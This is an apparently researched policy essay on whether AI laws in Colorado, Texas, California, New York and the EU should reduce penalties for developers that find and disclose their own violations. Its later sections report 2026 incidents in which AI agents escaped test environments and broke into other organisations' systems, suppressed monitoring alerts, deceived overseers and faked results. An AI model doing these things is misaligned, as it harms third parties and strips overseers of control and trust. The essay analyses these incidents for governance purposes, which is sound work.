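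Colorado's new AI act requires the attorney general to notify a firm of a violation before suing, if a cure seems possible. The firm then has 60 days to correct the violation. The attorney general need not offer this chance to a firm that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The cure provision expires in 2030. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation.

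The new act takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). FPF notes that the attorney general does not plan to enforce the act until the state finishes writing the detailed rules. The new act gives firms much less reason to look for violations, because a firm that has never tested its system will get the same 60 days as one that tests it every week.

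### The Texas defence

Texas still has a defence much like the one Colorado repealed. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA*. Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, a firm is not liable for a violation that it discovers through testing, feedback from anyone who believes a violation has occurred, or following a state agency's guidelines. The defence also covers violations found in an internal review if the firm substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework.

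Texas's defence, unlike Colorado's, does not expressly require the firm to correct the violation. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* also describes it as covering violations a company discovers and mentions no duty to correct them. Read literally, the act would protect a developer that found a violation in testing and left it in place. A court might well reject that reading, but the developer clearly does not have to tell the state what it found. Texas's environmental audit act requires much more of a chemical plant that wants immunity, including disclosure and correction.

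Texas also offers a cure period. The attorney general must notify the firm and wait 60 days before suing. The state cannot sue at all if, within that time, the firm corrects the violation, documents how it did so and changes its internal policies to prevent another. Otherwise the penalties are:

| Violation | Penalty |
|---|---:|
| One the firm could have cured, or a broken promise about a cure | $10,000 to $12,000 |
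| One that nobody can cure | $80,000 to $200,000 |
| One that continues | $2,000 to $40,000 a day |

A violation that continued for 100 days could therefore cost between $200,000 and $4 million.

The cure period removes much of the reason to search early. A firm that can correct a violation within 60 days pays no penalty even if the state finds the violation first, so finding it sooner saves the firm nothing. EPA's 60 days start instead when the firm discovers the violation, and a firm that waits for an investigation usually loses its penalty reduction.

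The defence is worth more for violations that nobody can cure. If a firm expects a one-in-five chance of a penalty for such a violation, the defence saves it between $16,000 and $40,000 on average. That might pay for some testing at a small company, but it is trivial for a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models).

The defence also has little to do with the safety of those models, because most of the act's prohibitions cover only deliberate conduct. For example, a firm may not build a system that intentionally encourages suicide or crime, or one intended to discriminate unlawfully. The main exceptions are rules on biometric data and on telling patients about the use of AI. Red-teaming will rarely uncover deliberate violations that a company doesn't already know about, although a large company might discover what one of its teams had done. Texas also cannot collect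 penalties over a system that nobody has deployed, which rules out penalties for many accidents during training and testing.

### Fines under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that reports its own violation may get a smaller fine, but the law does not specify how much smaller. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* reproduces the rules as amended in 2026. Article 99 lists ten factors for national authorities to consider when deciding whether to fine a company and how much. One is how they learned of the violation, particularly whether the company notified them. Others include how serious the violation was, whether it was intentional, what the company gained from it, and how far the company cooperated and limited the harm.

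The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited uses of AI, and €15 million or 3 percent for most other violations. The higher figure applies, except for smaller companies, for which the lower one applies. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million for a prohibited use.

Even a modest discount on such a fine could be worth more than anything EPA offers, but the company cannot calculate the discount in advance. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, it should be 80 percent if the chance of being caught is one in five, but Article 99 gives a company no reason to expect that figure or any other. The company is in a similar position to American firms before the Audit Policy.

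Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The European Commission has had the power to fine providers of these models since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps these fines at 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a provider that supplies misleading information or refuses access to a model.

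Article 101 gives the Commission a shorter list of factors to consider when setting a fine, and notifying the Commission is not among them. *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* summarises the factors as the seriousness and length of the violation and the provider's commitments, including those under codes of practice. The fine must also be proportionate, so the Commission could still give credit for a voluntary disclosure. But a frontier developer has less reason to expect credit than a company that uses AI to screen job applicants. OpenAI and Anthropic may soon learn how the Commission uses this discretion, since it reportedly plans to investigate both.

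### How these terms compare with EPA's

| Rule | Must the firm tell the regulator? | Must it correct the violation? | Relief | Is serious harm excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA's Audit Policy | Yes, within 21 days | Yes, normally within 60 days of discovery | 75% or 100% of the gravity-based penalty | Yes |
| Colorado's 2024 defence (repealed) | No, but deployers had a separate duty to report discrimination | Yes | Full | No |
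| Colorado's cure period (from 2027) | No, the state notifies the firm | Yes, within 60 days of notice | Full | Only if the state considers a cure impossible |
| Texas's defence | No | Not expressly | Full | No |
| Texas's cure period | Only after the state notifies the firm | Yes, within 60 days of notice | Full | No |
| EU, Article 99 | Yes, to earn credit for notifying | No, but it may reduce the fine | Discretionary | No, but it may increase the fine |
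| EU, Article 101 | Not mentioned | No, but commitments may count | Discretionary | No, but it may increase the fine |

The American defences offer more relief than EPA does and require less in return. EPA usually learns about the violation and can recover what the firm gained from it. A developer that qualifies for the Texas defence keeps any savings from skipping a safeguard. The state may never hear of the problem, in which case other developers cannot learn from it either. Texas's approach helps safety in one way, because engineers can test a system without worrying that a bad result will lead to a penalty under the act.

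The EU's rules are closer to the EPA's because they reward a company for reporting its own violations to the regulator. But they don't specify how much the penalty would be reduced, or list conditions that would let the company predict whether it would qualify.

### Duties to report incidents

Frontier developers also have mandatory reporting duties. The table covers the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53; New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*; and the EU AI Act.

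| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Frontier developers | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
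| EU, high-risk systems | Providers | 15 days, or less for the gravest incidents | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | Set by member states, up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches of providers' main duties |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

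California and New York define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, face the penalties in the table. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents, but neither state's act sets a fine for failing to report.

Both states require reports of "critical safety incidents", which include:

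- someone stealing, altering or gaining unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, if this leads to death or injury
- a developer losing control of a model, if this leads to death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
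- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

New York's 72-hour period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. As with EPA's 21-day period, the developer cannot extend it by delaying a formal conclusion. California's 15-day period begins when the developer "discovers" the incident, but SB 53 does not define that word.

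Members of the public cannot obtain these reports under either state's public records law, but enforcers may see them. New York's office must consider passing reports to the state attorney general, who can sue for penalties. California officials can share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. This is less protection than companies wanted when they sought a privilege for environmental audits, which would have kept the audits from regulators too.

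IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the legislature's first version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The enacted fines are a tenth of those amounts, which is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, and a discount on them would be smaller still.

### Reporting in the EU

Under EU rules, providers of high-risk AI systems, which include AI used in fields such as employment and education, must report a serious incident as soon as they establish that their system probably caused it (European Commission, *Article 73*). They have at most 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*). The limit is two days for widespread violations (Blue Note Logic, *Reporting of serious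 incidents*) and ten days for a death. The purpose is to detect risks early and ensure accountability, according to the Commission's announcement of draft guidance, *AI Act* (2025).

Partly because technical standards for high-risk systems were late, the EU has since delayed parts of the act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on July 24. The reporting duty for high-risk systems may therefore matter little until the rest of their rules apply.

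Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the act describes as having "systemic risk", report under Article 55 instead, "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information in the reports.

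The Commission considers commitments under the code when it sets a fine, so a provider that signs the code and reports on time may get a smaller one. This is the closest the EU's rules for these models come to rewarding disclosure.

### Violations that nobody has to report

The American definitions leave out many safety lapses. Under SB 53, for example, a developer might not have to report that its model broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, as long as nobody was hurt, the damage stayed far below $1 billion and the model had not deceived the developer.

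Large frontier developers in both states must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and follow it. If a developer promises to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons but releases one without the test, it could owe up to $1 million in California for breaking its own framework. SB 53 does not specifically require the developer to report the missed test, and offers no reduced penalty for doing so.

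Hiding the lapse would still be risky for the developer. It could face a separate penalty for a materially misleading statement about how well it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Every three months, or on another schedule, it must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. These rules make violations more likely to be detected. By the reasoning of the economic models, that should make a discount more attractive, but neither state offers one.

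### Combining a duty to report with credit

California or New York could reduce penalties for developers that find their own violations while still requiring them to report incidents. EPA already does this. A firm that discovers a violation voluntarily can qualify for reduced penalties even if the law requires it to disclose the violation.

Suppose a developer reviews its old records, though no rule or commitment requires it to. It finds that a model had deceived staff to avoid monitoring, and that the company had failed to watch the model as it had promised in its framework. If the deception qualifies as a critical safety incident, the developer must report it within 15 days under California's law or 72 hours under New York's. Under terms like EPA's, the developer could still get a smaller penalty for breaking its framework, because it chose to do the review.

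EPA's exact terms would fit AI developers poorly. Large frontier developers must follow their own frameworks, so a court or regulator could regard any test promised in a framework as legally required. Violations found through that test would not count as voluntary discoveries. EPA has the same problem with plants that must certify their compliance under the Clean Air Act, but AI developers largely write their own frameworks, so they might promise less testing in order to qualify for more penalty reductions. Colorado's repealed defence avoided this problem because it covered violations found through red teaming or internal review, whether or not another rule required the work.

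EPA's exclusion for serious harm would also disqualify most reportable incidents, since nearly all of them involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. The reduced penalties would mainly cover failures to follow a safety framework and other lapses that had not yet hurt anyone. Regulators would arguably most like to hear about these lapses, because there is still time to prevent the harm.

### Federal pressure and use so far

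The state laws may not last in their present form. IAPP describes a White House executive order that aims to limit state AI laws through federal lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law, but it can make states more cautious. In a statement attached to the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), the governor told state agencies to protect Texas's federal funding if federal law barred states from enforcing AI rules. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes the tension between New York's law and the administration's wish for a single federal standard. California and New York have partly prepared for such a standard, since both can let developers meet their incident reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule.

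No developer is publicly known to have used the Texas defence or to have received a smaller EU fine for reporting its own violation. Use of the Texas defence would be hard to see, because a developer needs it only if the state sues. Official reports should provide better information. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information about incidents each year from 2027, and New York's office must do so from 2028. Colorado's attorney general must report each year from 2028 how many firms got a chance to cure a violation and how many failed to. EU member states must tell the Commission each year about the fines they impose under Article 99. Like EPA's totals, these figures will leave out violations that firms correct without telling anyone.

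## Arguments for and against an audit policy for AI developers

Existing AI laws offer developers no fixed reduction in penalties for reporting their own violations. Some researchers have proposed legal protection for people who look for problems in AI systems. Most of this protection would cover outside testers, and several of these researchers distrust protection for the developers themselves.

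### Who would be protected

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which calls for independent auditors to check developers' safety claims, contains the proposal closest to EPA's bargain. Its glossary describes safe harbours as reduced penalties or immunity for those that find violations through systematic auditing, disclose them promptly and correct them, with exclusions for some serious or bad-faith cases. But the paper recommends protecting auditors and safety researchers. Auditors might turn down work on the riskiest systems for fear that a company will sue over a critical report that lowers its share price. Researchers fear that a developer will close their accounts for probing a model. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, describes similar protection for outside security researchers. Protecting auditors and researchers would not reduce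 a developer's penalties for its own violations.

Brundage and colleagues are wary of shielding developers from liability. They think the case for a shield is strongest where users deliberately misuse a system in a way that the developer could not have prevented even with the best available practices. They say a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would give companies "something for nothing". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) likewise treats liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for other safety rules. This criticism applies less to EPA's policy than to a general shield, because the policy waives only the punitive part of a government fine and does not affect private lawsuits.

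Other proposals would protect the information a firm reports instead of the firm itself. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, suggest letting companies combine and anonymise their reports, so that governments learn about problems without punishing those who looked for them. IAPS's earlier *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes varying the amount of detail by recipient to protect trade secrets.

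### The case for a discount

Developers know far more about their models than any regulator. They often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, sometimes with fewer safeguards, and nobody outside the company can examine the records of that use. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three other organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two organisations it had been able to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

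Governments also have few people who could do this work. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework under which CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, would evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation was not finished by a deadline. CAISI's staffing would therefore limit the effect of the requirement.

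Fear of liability may also lead developers to look less closely for problems. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a company must report only what its risk assessments reveal, and no law sets how thorough those must be, the company has a reason to skip them or do them badly. The storage yard owner who is better off not testing the soil has the same incentive. Nobody has measured how common this problem is at AI companies. If they resemble the large firms that EPA dealt with, fear will seldom stop them from testing altogether, but it may lead them to limit the scope of some tests and avoid writing down some findings.

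### Vague duties and few firms

AI laws contain few duties as clear as a factory's duty to file a chemical report, which EPA can easily check. Brundage and colleagues note that most existing rules only require companies to have some kind of safety and security policy. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers, sets no particular standards for what they disclose about managing catastrophic risks. A developer that promised "appropriate" monitoring could honestly doubt whether a lapse broke the law.

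EPA's practice of accepting reports that a firm "may have" broken a rule would help here. But EPA could resolve chemical reporting cases automatically only because compliance was easy to confirm, and an AI regulator would have to judge most disclosures one at a time. EPA's record also suggests that developers would first disclose clear violations that are easy to fix, such as publishing a document late, and would not report monitoring failures that might or might not be violations.

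A more practical objection is that there are few frontier AI developers to inspect. EPA depends on firms to inspect themselves because it regulates far too many facilities to visit. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories and argues that a government could assess them directly, perhaps faster and more independently than private assessors. The government could also place staff inside the companies, as Brundage and colleagues say American regulators do at the largest financial institutions and at nuclear plants.

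Even five companies can produce more records than inspectors can read, as Anthropic's 141,006 test runs suggest. Self-auditing would therefore still be useful, but some of EPA's terms would suit such a small industry badly. Developers test models continually, often in similar ways, so the rule against relief for repeat violations could soon make most of them ineligible for reduced penalties for the most common lapses. Anonymous reports would also do little to protect a company's identity, since readers could often guess which of the five had written one.

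### Leaving out serious harm

An AI policy that copied EPA's exclusion for serious harm would not cover the incidents that regulators most need to understand. Without the exclusion, a company whose carelessness had killed people could escape a fine by reporting the deaths.

One answer is to require developers to report serious incidents and offer relief only for lapses that have not yet hurt anyone. Brundage and colleagues note that in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, near-misses like these often give early warning of accidents. However, this arrangement works only if developers must report every incident that is too serious for relief, and in California there is a gap. If a model broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the incident could be too serious for relief but not serious enough to require a report.

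### Which tests would count as voluntary

If the tests a developer promised in its own safety framework counted as legally required, the developer would get no credit under EPA's terms for violations those tests found, and it could gain by promising less. AI developers have already committed to a good deal of testing. The EU's code of practice covers model evaluation, security and risk management, and METR's *Frontier AI regulations* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the code's signatories.

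Giving developers credit no matter how they found a violation, as Colorado's repealed law did, would sometimes reward them for work they already had to do. A better rule might set a legal minimum for testing and give credit only for violations found through work beyond it, even if the developer's own framework had promised that work. Developers could then promise more testing without losing credit for the results. Arnold and Llerena also want minimum requirements for risk assessments, but their reason is to stop companies from avoiding reports by not looking for risks.

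Suppose the law requires a developer to test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. If that test reveals a failure, the developer does not get a reduced penalty. But if the developer also searches last year's records for signs that a model evaded monitoring, which no law requires, it gets a reduced penalty for what it finds. Anthropic's search of its old test runs would probably have counted as voluntary under such a rule. Anthropic says it began the search because another company had disclosed an incident.

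### When disclosure would pay

California's law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a waiver can save a developer at most that much for each one. Suppose a developer discovers that it released a model without a safety test it had promised. The fine would be $1 million, and lawsuits, lost customers and extra work would cost it another $9 million once the lapse became known.

If it discloses the lapse, the regulator waives the fine and the developer loses $9 million. If it stays silent, it loses $10 million if someone finds out and nothing otherwise. Let p be the detection probability. A developer that cares only about its average costs discloses when

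$10 million × p > $9 million, or p > 90%.

Without the waiver, disclosure would cost a developer $10 million, so it would not pay unless detection was certain. The discount therefore matters only to developers that think their chance of being caught is above 90 percent.

More generally, let P be the fine, L the other losses if the developer is caught, and D the other losses if it discloses. The developer can expect to lose less by disclosing when p > D ÷ (P + L). The table shows how different terms change the result.

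| Terms | Cost of disclosing | Cost of being caught | Detection probability needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $1 million fine, waived on disclosure | $9 million | $10 million | 90% |
| $10 million fine, waived on disclosure | $9 million | $19 million | 47% |
| $1 million fine, with confidentiality that cuts the other losses to $3 million | $3 million | $10 million | 30% |
| $10 million fine and the same confidentiality | $3 million | $19 million | 16% |

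A waiver is worth more when the fine is larger, so the low penalties in state AI laws weaken any offer to waive them. Customers and courts could also encourage disclosure by punishing concealment. If being caught hiding the lapse doubled the developer's other losses to $18 million, disclosing would lose it less on average whenever the chance of being caught was above 47 percent, even with a $1 million fine.

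Confidentiality helps more than the larger fine in this example because most of the developer's losses come from people other than the regulator. California already offers some confidentiality for incident reports (CalMatters, 2025). But confidentiality protects a developer less when a lapse affects outsiders. If a developer's model has broken into another company's systems, the developer must warn that company to repair the damage, and the company may then sue or go to the press.

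More inspection moves more developers above the threshold without changing the threshold itself. If inspectors raised the chance of detection from 20 to 50 percent, a developer would still stay silent under the terms in the first row but would now disclose under those in the second and third.

A developer also has to decide whether to search for lapses. If a review of old records costs $500,000 and has a 20 percent chance of finding a lapse, then under the terms in the last row, reviewing the records and disclosing any lapse costs $1.1 million on average. Not looking costs $3.8 million × p, so the review pays for itself only if p is above 29 percent, compared with 16 percent for disclosing a known lapse. As with EPA's policy, it takes a stronger threat to make a firm look than to make it report. Many developers would also have reasons to look that this calculation leaves out, such as preventing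 a worse accident.

### How whistleblowers change the odds

An AI developer's own employees may be more likely than an inspector to expose a violation. If 20 people know about a lapse and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. With 45 people, the chance is 90 percent, which is high enough to make disclosure worthwhile for the developer even with a $1 million fine.

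Real employees do not decide independently whether to report a lapse. They may share the same loyalty to the company or fear of it, so a lapse known to three people could stay secret for years. Legal protection like California's does not always give people the confidence to speak. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying rewards to whistleblowers who reveal that a company has misled its auditors.

Under an EPA-style policy, a company could lose its penalty reduction if an employee reported a violation first. That risk would push managers to disclose quickly, but it could also tempt the company to tell fewer people about a problem, which would slow the repair.

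### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, discovered that an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) had broken into its systems. It announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose agent it was. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI received a security alert about its own systems on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed its responsibility on July 21. Its agents had left a test environment that was supposed to be isolated.

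Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on July 23 and identified its three incidents by the next day. It notified the affected organisations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. The earliest incidents dated from April. Meta disclosed a similar escape at about the same time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

OpenAI apparently had no duty to report its incident under California's AI law. A state emergency official told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena had thought this likely in July, because nobody was hurt and it was unclear whether the models had deceived OpenAI or shown a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

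EPA's conditions offer a rough way to compare the two companies' disclosures, although neither company was reporting a violation under such a policy. OpenAI disclosed its role within two days of the security alert. But in late May, a team at the company had noticed agents using the internet without permission. Under EPA's test, the 21-day disclosure period might have begun then, because one employee's knowledge can be enough to start it. Hugging Face had also announced the break-in first, so investigators might have traced it to OpenAI anyway. Anthropic would have had a better claim to credit because it searched on its own initiative, disclosed within a week of finding the incidents, and told organisations about intrusions they might never have discovered. Either company could still have been denied relief if a regulator regarded breaking into another company's systems as serious harm.

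### METR's investigation

OpenAI also invited outsiders to study what its agents had done. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report, found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) described that number as far larger than previously believed.

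The terms of the investigation gave OpenAI considerable control. OpenAI set the period that the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from removals noted in the report. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 long transcripts. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed some matters.

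METR worried that its report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. It acknowledged that this concern had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. An investigator that needs an invitation must weigh candour against future access. METR has since called for developers to track such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

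### The official response

OpenAI faced further scrutiny from states after its disclosure. In August, a group of state attorneys general demanded more information from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had already begun investigating after the attack, which he later called "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

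Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, accusing it of misleading the public and creating a public nuisance by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a court to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices at issue. The complaint draws on OpenAI's own publications, including a report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified, and pointed to the detailed reports it had published.

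Reduced penalties under California's AI law would not have protected OpenAI from these claims, because they rest on other state laws. Firms that wanted more than EPA's policy offered complained about the same problem, that one agency's promise does not bind anyone else.

In Europe, OpenAI and Anthropic both handed over documents voluntarily. The EU's AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The EU's AI Act exempts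 research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers these tests.

### What other developers might learn

A cautious lawyer could conclude from these events that a company should publish as little as possible. OpenAI's reports supplied material for a lawsuit, and the documents it volunteered led to formal requests for more. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that while reporting remained voluntary, companies that offered information would attract more scrutiny than those that kept quiet. Rightly or not, firms drew a similar lesson from the Coors fine in the 1990s.

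OpenAI also had reasons to disclose its role. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI's part in it might have come out later anyway. Bonta's complaint accuses the company of a lack of transparency, and hiding its role would have made that charge much stronger. Nobody can say how much worse OpenAI would have fared if it had stayed silent, because no developer is known to have hidden a similar incident and been caught.

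Anthropic's experience will be more informative, because it found incidents that the victims had missed. If the Commission fines the two companies similarly, other developers will have reason to think that searching for problems won't reduce their penalties. If it treats Anthropic more leniently and cites its disclosure as the reason, they will have their first real evidence that disclosure can help. The comparison will be imperfect because the incidents differed. Anthropic blamed a misconfigured test environment that left internet access open, whereas OpenAI's models broke through controls designed to keep them offline.

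The incidents are also evidence that developers will disclose without a promise of reduced penalties, since neither company had been given one. Anthropic may have wanted to protect its reputation, or to reach the public before a victim or an employee did. Its review also came two days after OpenAI's disclosure, much as other telephone companies came forward after GTE. If OpenAI had instead sent a confidential report to a state office, Anthropic might not have known to look. A regulator that offers confidentiality would therefore need another way to warn other developers quickly.

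### Aviation's protected reporting

American aviation has two schemes that protect people who report problems. The first is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for pilots, air traffic controllers and other workers. NASA has no power to punish anyone, and it removes identifying details before it shares what it learns. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it to NASA within 10 days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, may still find a violation but generally imposes no penalty. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025), a paper on AI incidents in finance, treats the system as a model for letting people report problems without fear of discipline, except in cases of gross negligence.

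The FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, which is for companies such as airlines, is closer to EPA's policy. A company must report an inadvertent violation before the FAA learns of it, stop the violation immediately, and agree on a lasting fix. The FAA then normally closes the case without a fine.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of AI governance, describes the scholar Chatzipanagiotis's proposal to apply aviation's principles to the EU's rules on AI incidents. Reporting would be separate from liability, and independent authorities would investigate. That would address METR's difficulty, because an investigator with a legal right of access does not depend on the developer's goodwill. A body like NASA could also collect reports of near-misses from engineers at several developers and circulate warnings without naming anyone, although anonymity would be harder to protect among five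 companies than among thousands of pilots.

People who report problems may still fear their employer even when the regulator protects them. Before two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the FAA had let Boeing certify 96 percent of the aircraft's parts itself. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys of Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, in which 39 percent perceived undue pressure from management and 29 percent feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. Aviation's voluntary schemes also operate alongside mandatory accident reports and detailed technical standards, which AI mostly lacks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests a similar mix for AI, with mandatory incident reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for those who use their models. It would also let agencies share anonymised findings with other companies.

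### Penalties for silence

A government could also require developers to report a wider range of incidents and punish those that fail to. Arnold and Llerena favour this approach. They would require developers to report stolen models or a loss of control even if no harm resulted, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures. They would also give agencies the power to investigate, because a short summary seldom explains what went wrong. The Next Web reports that OpenAI now also wants California to strengthen its law. A company that expects to disclose its own incidents anyway has good reason to want its competitors to do the same.

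If the regulator offers no waiver, reporting costs the developer in the earlier example $10 million, made up of a $1 million fine and $9 million of other losses. With a separate $10 million fine for failing to report, being caught would cost $20 million, so reporting is cheaper if the chance of detection is above 50 percent. Raising the fine for failing to report to $40 million would lower this threshold to 20 percent. Waiving the original $1 million fine as well would lower it only to 18 percent. When penalties are as small as those in today's state laws, fining developers for failing to report encourages disclosure much more than waiving the original fine does.

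A developer can report only what it knows, so a heavy fine for concealing known incidents could make ignorance more attractive, unless the law also requires a minimum amount of testing or rewards developers for what they find beyond that minimum. Short deadlines can also cause problems. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require reports within 72 hours, down from 15 days in an earlier bill, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Arnold and Llerena would let a developer send a simple notice first if a full report would interfere with containing the incident, then provide the details once the incident is under control.
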